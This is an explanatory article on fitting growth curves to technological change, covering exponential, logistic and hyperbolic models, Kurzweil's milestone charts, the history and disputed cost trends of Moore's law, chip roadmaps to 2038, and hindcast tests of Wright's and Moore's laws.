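# Fitting Curves to Long-Run Technological Change: Moore's Law and Sequences of Revolutions

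## Two kinds of data and the curves fitted to them

Technology forecasters often fit a curve to dated records of past change and extend it beyond the last record. The best-known result is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years since 1975. Some writers have applied the same method to history as a whole. They plot events such as the arrival of agriculture, printing, the steam engine and the computer on one graph, find that the gaps between them shrink, and calculate when the next one should occur.

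The two exercises start from very different data. A transistor count is a number with a unit, and anyone with the chip and a microscope can check it. Ken Shirriff's *Counting the transistors in the 8086 processor* (2023) gives a count of 19,618 for Intel's 1978 chip, while Intel's usual figure is 29,000. The larger figure includes sites in the chip's memory and logic arrays where the designers could have put a transistor but didn't. Counts for modern chips also depend on the counting rule. Shimpi's *Counting Transistors* (2011) explains that Intel's Sandy Bridge has either 995 million or 1.16 billion transistors, depending on which rule is used. AnandTech's *AMD Revises Bulldozer Transistor Count* reports that the chipmaker AMD had mistakenly told reviewers that a chip with 1.2 billion transistors had 2 billion. People could track down all of these discrepancies because there was a physical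 object to count. The discrepancies are also small relative to the trend. For a quantity that doubles every two years, the gap between the two 8086 figures equals a little over a year of growth.

A measured series consists of repeated measurements of one quantity in a fixed unit. A milestone list is a dated list of events that someone judged to be major turning points, with no common unit. "The invention of agriculture", for example, has no single object to measure, so an author has to decide that a change spread over many centuries and several regions was one event, that it belongs on the list, and what date to give it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) plotted agriculture on a chart that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer, and wrote that his figures "reflect my view of key developments". He argued that the pattern survives when other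 people's lists replace his own, but granted that those lists give different dates for the same event.

Kurzweil combined the two kinds of data in a single argument. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the reasoning at length. He argued that evolution uses the methods produced by one stage to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. In his view, technology continues biological evolution, and when one technical approach nears its limit, another takes over. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers and concluded that the growth had begun long before the integrated circuit. He therefore treated Moore's law as the fifth approach in a row and as "one manifestation (among many)" of a general acceleration. Combining the data is attractive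 because chip data are precise but cover only a few decades, while a milestone list covers billions of years. The two still need separate examination, because an exact transistor count doesn't make the date of agriculture more exact.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

An exponential curve has the formula

y = a·exp(bt)

where t is time, a is the value at t = 0 and b is the growth rate. The quantity grows in proportion to its own size, and its doubling time is constant at ln 2/b, or about 0.693/b. A growth rate of 0.35 a year gives a doubling roughly every two years. However long the growth runs, the value at any given date is finite.

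A logistic curve adds a ceiling, L:

y = L/(1 + c·exp(−bt))

The constant c fixes the starting point, since y = L/(1 + c) at t = 0. The Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst introduced the ceiling to refine Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows exponentially (ThatsMaths, *A Simple Growth Function*, 2013). While y is far below L, the growth rate is close to b and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. The rate is proportional to 1 − y/L, the fraction of the ceiling that remains, so it falls to half of b when y reaches half of L. This is the inflection point, where yearly additions peak and begin to shrink.

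A hyperbolic curve has the formula

y = C/(t* − t)

The singularity date, t*, is when the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinity. Suppose this date is 100 years away and y is now 1, so C = 100. Then y reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after another 25 and 8 after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes 100 years in total.

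The exponential and the hyperbola come out of a single equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses to model AI systems that help to improve AI:

dy/dt = k·y^r

The solution is an exponential when r = 1 and the hyperbola above when r = 2. Any r greater than 1 produces a singularity date. A higher r means stronger feedback. When r = 2, doubling the quantity quadruples its absolute growth rate. A narrow class of growth lies between exponential growth and growth with a singularity date. If dy/dt = y·log(y), the exponent itself grows exponentially, and this "double exponential" eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential without becoming infinite at any date.

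Kurzweil claims double-exponential growth for computing and says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite. The "Singularity" he places in 2045 is a period of extremely fast change, not the singularity date of a hyperbola. One can also fit a hyperbola without expecting any quantity to become infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must fail before that point, and the Forethought paper recommends reading t* the same way.

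### Logarithmic axes

A semi-log plot has a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, so equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential is a straight line because ln y = ln a + bt. A logistic curve follows nearly the same line at first and then bends toward the horizontal, while a hyperbola bends upward.

A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law, y = k·x^n, looks straight on it because ln y = ln k + n·ln x. A hyperbola looks straight too, with a slope of −1, if the horizontal axis shows the time left until t*, so the analyst has to choose t* before drawing the graph.

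Kurzweil's milestone charts are log-log plots of the years until the next event against the years before the present. A straight line with a slope of 1 means that the wait for the next event is a fixed fraction of how long ago the event happened. Equal steps along the time axis toward the present go from 10,000 years ago to 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and then to a tenth and a hundredth of a year. The axis never reaches the present, because zero has no logarithm. It can't show future dates either, because they would be negative numbers of years ago, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

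Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before publication. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that the extension was not valid because of the nature of a logarithmic time axis. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly objected more broadly that the same chart, drawn by Benjamin Franklin in 1800, would have pointed to a singularity in 1800. Kelly is clearly right about the older events, since moving "the present" by two centuries hardly changes the age of something that happened ten thousand years ago.

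In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) restated his rule that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and only after checking that the growth will not level off. He wrote that his log-log charts show only that change has accelerated, so on his reading forecasters cannot use them to date the next revolution.

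### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

It is hard to tell from the data alone whether growth will level off. Suppose we compare three curves that start at 1 and have the same value of b: an exponential that doubles each period, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 (so c = 999), and another logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
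|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five periods, the exponential is about 3 percent above the curve with the lower ceiling, a smaller gap than the roughly 17 percent difference between Intel's two transistor counts for Sandy Bridge. After ten periods the exponential is twice as high as that curve, and after fifteen it is about thirty-four times as high. A forecaster at period five could estimate the growth rate well but would know almost nothing about the ceiling.

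Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, proved a stronger version of this by constructing a family of S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. Even unlimited, error-free data from below that halfway point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Three error-free points do determine a true logistic curve, but a little noise in early data leaves its ceiling very uncertain.

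Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues observed that they usually put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Their usual example is peak oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, many others later announced an imminent peak, and production kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, describes the same bias: fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. It recommends making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Replacing an exponential with a logistic curve therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious forecast. If a ceiling exists, the exponential will eventually come out too high, but a logistic curve fitted before the midpoint will often come out too low.

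### Good fits and good forecasts

R² is the usual measure of how closely a curve fits its data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared errors to the sum of the squared deviations from the average. It is 1 when the curve passes through every point and 0 when the curve fits no better than a flat line at the average.

Almost any smooth rising curve will have a high R² on data that rise steadily. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of the first six values of the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 (periods zero to five) has an R² above 0.999. Extended to period fifteen, it gives about 30,000, where the true value is 970. The OTexts textbook page *Evaluating the regression model* gives another example, in which a regression of Australian air passenger numbers on rice production in Guinea has an R² of 0.958 because both happened to be rising. Such a relationship may even give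 passable forecasts for a short while before it fails.

J. Scott Armstrong's *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) collects many results of this sort. One group of interest-rate models fitted past data with an R² as high as 0.996, but predicted the next month less accurately than the assumption that nothing would change. In 1945 the economist Milton Friedman built a statistical model of alloys for turbine blades that fitted the existing tests very well. He used it to design two new alloys that it predicted would last several hundred hours at high temperature, but both broke in under four hours. A comparison of 13 methods across 1,001 series is more representative. The methods' ranking by fit had a correlation of 0.49 with their ranking by accuracy one period ahead, but only 0.2 six periods ahead. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate, especially further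 ahead.

The better test is out-of-sample accuracy, meaning accuracy on data not used to fit the curve. The analyst withholds the most recent observations, fits the curve to the rest and compares its forecasts with the withheld data. A hindcast is a forecast made using only the data available at some earlier date, then compared with what happened. Armstrong also wants every method compared with a simple benchmark, such as a forecast of "no change". For an exponential trend, a natural benchmark is to assume that the previous decade's growth rate continues.

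Critics have objected that the people who run such tests already know the outcomes. The forecaster Spyros Makridakis responded by repeating a large forecasting competition with forecasts made before the outcomes existed, and the findings were similar. Published error bands are a poor substitute for testing. According to Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a confidence interval rests on the assumptions of the model behind it, so a wrong model can easily produce a narrow interval.

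### Questions to ask of a fitted curve

To judge any of these curves, a reader first needs to know what it measures, in what unit, and whether somebody else could repeat the measurement. The next consideration is the number of independent observations, which is often far smaller than the number of points on the graph. Forty annual values of a steadily rising series hold much less information than forty separate experiments, because each value is close to the one before. The reader also needs to know whether anyone has tested the curve by hindcasting, and which rival it was compared with.

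Knowing something about the mechanism, the process that is supposed to sustain or stop the growth, helps with estimating the curve as well as explaining it. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy early points from a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew the growth rate in advance. The gain is real but easy to overrate, because these are averages over 500 runs and the simulation only allowed ceilings from 0 to 2, a range already centred on the right answer.

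The last question is how the forecast horizon compares with the length of the record. The horizon is the time from the final data point to the date being forecast. A ten-year forecast extends a fifty-year record by a fifth but triples the length of a five-year record.

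## Transistor density and cost since 1965

Moore's law began as a ten-year forecast based on five data points. In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits (complete circuits formed on a single piece of silicon). In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that these circuits would make electronics much cheaper and tried to predict how many components each would contain.

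His reasoning started from manufacturing cost. Making and packaging a simple chip cost nearly the same however many components it held, so adding components at first made each one cheaper. But each extra component was another place where a defect could ruin the chip, and the yield (the share of chips that work) fell. Beyond some size the losses outweighed the savings. Moore gave no formula, but a simple one reproduces the shape of his curve:

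cost per component = C·exp(n/N)/n

Here C is the cost of making one chip, n is the number of components, and N is larger when the process has fewer defects. The cost per component is lowest at n = N, where it is about 2.7C/N. If engineers halve the defect rate, N doubles, so the minimum occurs at twice as many components and half the cost per component.

Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. He based his longer forecast on actual circuits. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Moore (1995) explained that the first point was a single transistor from 1959. He had also assumed that the most complex circuit at any time would be only slightly larger than the one with the lowest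 cost per component, because costs rose so steeply beyond that size. Along the line, the number of components doubled every year. Sixteen doublings from one component give 65,536, so he forecast 65,000 components per chip in 1975.

Moore forecast further ahead than his data went back, and he gave no error range. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), pointed out that Moore's article merges two arguments, one from cost curves and one from existing chips. On the cost curves, the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Another decade of that growth gives about 11,000 components, a sixth of Moore's figure. Moore later told an interviewer, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that "the accuracy of the plot was not my principal objective". He wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

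Moore's forecast was still close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the following ten years, where Moore had expected ten. His example for 1975 was a memory chip of 16,384 bits, which he plotted at about 32,000 components. Tuomi regards the forecast as wrong, because Intel stopped making that chip within months and it was probably never the cheapest per component. Intel's 8080 processor, from the same period, had only 4,500 transistors. Moore's figure was too high by a factor of two after a decade as a forecast of the most complex chip, which is very good for so little data, but it has much weaker support as a forecast of the chip with the lowest cost per component.

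### The 1975 revision

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, divided the growth since 1959 into three parts and asked how long each could continue.

| Source of growth | Increase, 1959–1975 | Equivalent doublings | Moore's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold | 4.3 | Continue at the same rate |
| Finer lines | about 32-fold | 5.0 | Continue at the same rate |
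| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.6 | At most another fourfold |

Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to further reducing the number of defects per unit area, which would let manufacturers keep making larger chips. Line widths had fallen from about 25 micrometres to 5 and were still far from any limit set by the size of atoms. By "cleverness" he meant layouts that used less of the surface for wiring and for the gaps isolating components, but the room for such savings was running out. His example was the charge-coupled device, a memory that passes packets of charge between neighbouring electrodes. It needs no electrical contacts inside the array, so its designers had already packed the electrodes almost as tightly as possible.

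Without the cleverness, the other two sources of growth give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. Moore suggested that by about 1980 the number of components would take two years to double, twice as long as before. He forecast this structural break, a lasting change in the rate of a trend, by looking at the trend's causes. He also expected chips with several million components within ten years. The one-megabit memory chip that Intel had developed by the mid-1980s held about two million, counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit.

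Tuomi found a weakness in Moore's arithmetic. Moore took the 65,000-fold increase that annual doubling required and divided it by the 640-fold increase from the other two sources to get the factor of 100. With the 32,000 components on Moore's own graph, cleverness accounts for a factor of about 50, which is still more than finer lines contributed, so his conclusion holds. But with one component per bit, the factor is only 26, and finer lines become the largest source.

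Moore also changed the quantity he was forecasting. His 1965 forecast was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, and his 1975 forecast was for the most complex chip available. Tuomi notes that by 1979 Moore was labelling the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 fell one to three orders of magnitude below it. Design had become a bottleneck because engineers could make more components than they knew how to use, except in products such as memory chips, which repeat one simple pattern.

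### How shrinking reduced cost and raised speed

Factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The cost of a transistor is

cost per transistor = wafer cost/(working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

Manufacturers print the circuit pattern with light, so a single exposure can define a million transistors or a billion. If they shrink every length to 0.7 of its former size, each transistor takes up 0.49 of its former area, and about twice as many fit on the wafer. The new process usually costs more per wafer, so shrinking saves money only when density grows faster than wafer cost. For example, if a wafer costs 20 percent more and the yield stays the same, the cost per transistor falls to 1.2/2, or 60 percent, of what it was.

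Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out rules for shrinking them. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls a current through a channel. Dennard's group divided all its dimensions and its operating voltage by the same factor, k. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant, so the smaller transistor behaves much like the original.

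| Quantity | Change after dividing dimensions and voltage by k | For k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | k² | about 2 |
| Switching time | 1/k | about 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | about 0.5 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

The last row follows from the formula for switching power, P = C·V²·f, where C is now the capacitance (the charge needed per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Capacitance falls by a factor of k, the square of the voltage falls by k², and frequency rises by k, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so its total power is unchanged. A chip of a given size could therefore have twice the transistors and run 40 percent faster without producing more heat.

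Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage further. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the operating voltage to preserve speed. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. Even an ideal silicon transistor at room temperature leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold. The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. If the voltage stays fixed, halving a transistor's area and raising its frequency by a factor of 1.4 leaves its power unchanged. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area and produce twice the heat.

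Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz, and the Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz in 2004, a doubling about every 2.7 years. Chipmakers then held clock speeds down and put several processors on one chip. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts. At the old rate, it would have passed 600,000. Transistor counts kept rising, so a forecaster watching only the counts would have missed the slowdown in clock speeds.

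### Roadmaps and self-fulfilling forecasts

Chipmakers and their suppliers also came to use Moore's law as a timetable. A new generation of chips needs printing machines, masks, light-sensitive chemicals and design software that all work at the new dimensions. Different companies supply these, and each has to begin development years ahead. They need to finish at about the same time, because a company that finishes early has no customers and one that finishes late can delay all the others. In the 1990s the American semiconductor industry began publishing a shared roadmap, which grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. It set target dimensions for each year and marked the ones that nobody yet knew how to reach.

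A forecast that an industry uses for planning affects the outcome. When firms aim at a date and arrive near it, the data reflect their investment decisions as well as the difficulty of the engineering. The trend therefore looks smoother than the technology alone would make it, and successive points give less independent evidence. Extending the trend also means assuming that enough firms will keep paying for the next step. Intel chose not to when it left the memory market in the mid-1980s. It had a leading one-megabit chip but estimated that it would need $400 million of new facilities to compete, at a time when nobody in the market was making money.

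Roadmaps can't have started the trend, since the growth Moore described in 1965 and 1975 came before them. Tuomi also rejects the idea that Moore's law drove the industry. He attributes the rapid growth to unusual economic conditions, in which users could absorb almost any improvement that manufacturers supplied. He notes that the roadmap's 2001 edition defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, the popular version, but based its near-term microprocessor forecasts on a doubling every three years.

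The last edition of that roadmap appeared in 2016, but the industry still needs to coordinate. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with manufacturers and equipment makers, says that no company can continue the trend alone. Its roadmaps are now one of the industry's common guides.

### Tuomi's charge and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi's main criticism was that people had preserved Moore's law by changing its meaning. In 1965 it described a yearly doubling of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 it became a doubling every two years on the most complex chips. During the 1980s the usual figure became 18 months, and by the 1990s writers were applying the law to processor performance and then to the price of computing. Moore denied ever having said 18 months and recalled that an Intel colleague had reached that figure by combining the two-year doubling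 of components with rising clock speeds. Yet in 2002 Intel's own website attributed an 18-month doubling of transistors to Moore's 1965 article.

Small changes in the doubling time matter over long periods. Over 40 years, a quantity that doubles every year grows about 100 million times as much as one that doubles every three years. Tuomi tested the popular version of Moore's Law, in which transistor counts double every 18 months, on Intel's processors, starting from the 4004 with its 2,250 transistors. At that rate, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors in 2000 than its actual 42 million. When he fitted separate trends to different periods, the doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

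He had doubts about the data points too. A graph has to place each chip in one year, but a chip may stay on sale for a decade. The 16-kilobit memory chip could be placed in 1976, when it first became available, or in about 1983, going by volume shipped. Processors also changed between versions. Intel's 300-megahertz Celeron had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because Intel had moved fast memory onto the same piece of silicon.

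These findings refute the 18-month version for Intel processors, but they are much weaker evidence against Moore's two-year version. Between the 4004 and the Pentium 4, the average doubling time was very close to two years. Tuomi's 54-month figure covers a few product families and includes their cheaper variants, while Moore's later forecast was about the most complex chips. Doubling every two years from the 4004 would give about 214 billion transistors in 2024, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor, announced that year, has 208 billion. That is a close match over 53 years, but it also supports Tuomi, because Blackwell is a graphics processor, not a general-purpose one like the 4004. It also consists of two joined pieces of silicon, each with about 104 billion transistors.

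Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 that the exact wording of Moore's law mattered little to his argument, because many measures of information technology were growing exponentially. He said the most important was how much computing a dollar could buy. *The Singularity Is Near* lists several of these measures with different doubling or halving times. The table lists them alongside later events.

| Measure | Doubling or halving time in Kurzweil's list | What happened later |
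|---|---|---|
| Transistors in Intel processors | 2.0 years | Growth continued, with help from larger and joined chips |
| Processor clock speed | 2.7 years | Nearly levelled off after 2004 |
| Average price of a transistor | 1.6 years | Slowed sharply in the 2010s |
| Cost per transistor per clock cycle | 1.1 years | Lost most of the contribution from clock speed after 2004 |
| Memory bits per dollar | 1.5 years | Slowed in the 2010s and reversed in 2026 |

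Kurzweil was right that a misquoted definition doesn't refute exponential growth, but his measures weren't independent. If the price of a transistor halves every 1.6 years and clock speed doubles every 2.7 years, the cost per transistor cycle halves about once a year, which is nearly the 1.1 years he lists. That measure therefore had to slow when clock speeds stalled. Computing still kept getting cheaper because designers used many processors in parallel and built circuits for particular tasks. Kurzweil's broader claim can hold despite such slowdowns only if its supporters choose the measure before they see which series keeps growing. His evidence from before the integrated circuit raises separate questions about comparing different machines.

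### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nanometres?

Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The cost condition has been the most disputed part of the law since the early 2010s. The dispute centres on the "28 nanometre" generation, which reached volume production in 2011. Such names once corresponded to a dimension on the chip but now label successive manufacturing processes.

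The consultant Handel Jones estimated in the 2010s that the cost of a logic gate, a small group of transistors that performs one operation, stopped falling at 28 nanometres and then rose. This is plausible because the next generation's features were too fine for existing machines to print in a single exposure, so manufacturers had to expose some layers twice. They then moved to FinFETs, transistors with a raised channel that reduces leakage but takes more steps to make. Wafer costs rose quickly while density grew more slowly. Google's Milind Shah presented a similar result at a conference in 2023, with the cost per transistor roughly flat since 28 nanometres.

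Intel disagreed. In 2017 its engineers presented figures in which the cost per transistor kept falling at its 14 and 10 nanometre generations, because Intel had increased density by more than usual. Intel had access to its actual costs, but the 10 nanometre figure was partly a forecast. That process reached volume production years late because of poor yields, and the expected cost at good yields is a poor guide to what the chips cost in the meantime.

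An independent estimate falls between the two positions. In 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology modelled what a chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost in each generation. Their figure fell from $2,433 at 90 nanometres in 2004 to $453 at 28 nanometres in 2011 and $233 at 7 nanometres in 2018, then rose slightly to $238 at 5 nanometres in 2020. The cost halved about every three years between 2004 and 2011, but only about once between 2011 and 2018.

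The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Some use the price a customer pays, which includes the manufacturer's profit, while others use the manufacturer's own cost. Yields on a new process start low and improve with time, so the result may also depend on whether analysts compare processes at the same age or on the same date. Densities quoted for pure logic overstate the gain on a real chip, which also has memory and analogue circuits that shrink less. The evidence strongly supports a large slowdown in the decline of cost per transistor after 28 nanometres. It doesn't establish that the decline stopped there, although it may well have stopped by 5 nanometres. None of these figures includes the cost of design, which has risen greatly and which only high-volume products can easily absorb.

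### Chip scaling in late 2026

The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production with its N2 process at the end of 2025. TSMC advertises that a chip with a typical mix of circuits has at least 15 percent more transistors per unit area in N2 than in its previous process. It plans to begin production with a later process, A14, in 2028, and expects logic density to be more than 20 percent higher than in N2. If density doubled every two years, it would more than double between the start of N2 production and the start of A14 production.

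Gains in speed and power are similarly modest. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports that A14 should deliver 14 percent more performance or use 23 percent less power than N2P, an improved version of N2. Under Dennard scaling, each generation made transistors roughly 40 percent faster and also halved the power each one used. Wong, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that demand has never been higher but improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl".

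The outlook to 2038 depends on what one measures. Engineers build logic from standard cells, small blocks placed in rows. The distance between neighbouring transistor gates largely determines a cell's width. According to imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, the cell's height is the number of parallel metal lines that cross it times the spacing between them. At N2, six lines 22 nanometres apart give a height of 132 nanometres. The figures below combine Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) with TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column is roughly calculated from gate spacing times cell height.

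| Generation | Roadmap date | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

This is a doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years would give a 64-fold increase over the same twelve years. Gate spacing shrinks by less than a fifth over the period and stays at about 42 nanometres from A10, around 2030, to A5. Nearly all the improvement comes from shorter cells. An imec researcher quoted by eeNews Europe says the contribution from cell redesign has been growing since the 7 nanometre generation. In 1975 Moore expected clever layout to contribute little before long, but it is now one of the main sources of growth.

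Imec presents this as a continuation of Moore's law, while Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, describes it as a redefinition. The roadmap also includes measures that grow much faster than logic density. AI processors sit beside their memory on a layer of silicon called an interposer. Imec expects the memory density of this layer to rise 7.5-fold between the N2 and A2 generations, the latter of which it places around 2041, and the bandwidth per unit area of some of that memory to grow 200-fold from A14 to A2. All these measures could matter to users, but they aren't interchangeable. A forecaster who speaks only of "Moore's law continuing" could mean any of them, which is the ambiguity Tuomi complained about.

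Much of the later improvement depends on the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), a new device that stacks the two complementary types of transistor used in logic circuits, which today sit side by side. Its expected arrival has moved repeatedly. One earlier roadmap, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, had CFETs arriving in 2028. Another, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, put them around 2032. The mid-2026 roadmap moved the date to about 2033. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, gave 2036 as the date for real commercial use, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026).

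IBM is more optimistic. In June 2026 it announced a stacked design called Nanostack. *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026) reports that the design could allow at least a decade of further scaling. According to 凤凰网, IBM thinks production could begin within five years, but no company has yet announced a schedule for mass-producing CFETs. A laboratory demonstration is good evidence that a device can work, but much weaker evidence of when a factory can make billions of them cheaply. Stacking also brings back the heat problem, because more transistors share the same surface for cooling.

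Processors keep data they need quickly in static random-access memory, or SRAM, which normally uses six transistors for each bit. Adding dense memory to processors raised their transistor counts quickly in the 1990s, but in the 2020s memory has shrunk more slowly than logic and has limited the density of the whole chip. TSMC's densest SRAM cell occupied 0.021 square micrometres in its 5 nanometre process of 2020 and the same area in N3E, a 3 nanometre process that followed about three years later. Density improved again with N2, where TSMC reported about 38 megabits per square millimetre, roughly a tenth more than in its 3 nanometre processes. SRAM is hard to shrink because its transistors are already close together, and small random differences between them can make a cell lose its data.

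Wafer prices have risen at the same time. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports in 2025 put an N2 wafer at about $30,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for a 3 nanometre wafer. If those figures are correct and yields are equal, each transistor is about 30 percent more expensive on N2, even with a 15 percent gain in density. TSMC's own costs may have risen by less, because strong demand for AI chips lets it charge more.

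The gap between price and cost is easiest to see in dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the main memory of most computers. Its price rose steeply in 2026 as AI companies bought huge quantities and manufacturers moved production to the specialised memory that AI processors use. New factories take years to build, so supply couldn't catch up quickly. A graph of memory bits per dollar therefore turned downward even though making a bit hadn't become correspondingly harder. In the mid-1980s, overcapacity pushed memory prices so low that manufacturers lost money, and the same graph would have made progress in production look faster than it was.

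## Cost trends of many technologies tested against their own past

The price record of one product is little guide to how reliable price trends are in general, because its trend may have held by luck. So researchers have pooled the records of dozens of technologies, made forecasts using only the data from before chosen past dates, and measured the errors. Most of this work uses the Performance Curve Database, which the statistician Béla Nagy and his collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. It covers products as different as transistors, beer, aluminium and solar panels.

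The usual measure of progress is the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit, such as a watt of solar capacity. This makes very different products comparable, but it ignores most changes in quality. For example, a television set counts as one unit regardless of how good its picture is.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for unit cost. The oldest comes from aircraft manufacturing, where the American engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed to build one more fell by the same fraction (summarised in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, 2026). Under Wright's law, the general version of this pattern, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production.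 Under the general form of Moore's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced.

In the table, C is unit cost, t is time, x is cumulative production and q is production in the current year. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from past data.

| Formula | Equation | Performance in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | C = B·x^(−w) | Best overall |
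| Wright, with production lagged one year | as above, using last year's x | Close to Wright |
| Moore | C = B·exp(−at) | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | C = B·q^(−s) | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | C = B·x^(−w)·q^(−s) | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | C = B·x^(−w)·exp(−at) | Large, erratic errors |

A technology qualified if it had at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data and its unit had stayed the same. The longest record covered 39 years. For each technology and every possible starting year, the researchers fitted each formula to the earlier data alone and forecast all the later years in the record. They measured errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half the true cost.

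Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, but its advantage over Moore's law was only borderline statistically significant. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so accuracy depended far more on whether the product was easy to predict, as beer and aluminium were, than on the choice of formula. Goddard's formula, which includes only economies of scale, did nearly as well as the others, so much of what looks like learning from experience may come from larger factories.

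Nordhaus's formula combines Wright's law and Moore's law, and it fitted past data well. But time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. It may give one a huge effect and the other an opposite effect, which cancel in the past data but not in the forecast. Nagy and colleagues removed the formula from their final comparison for this reason.

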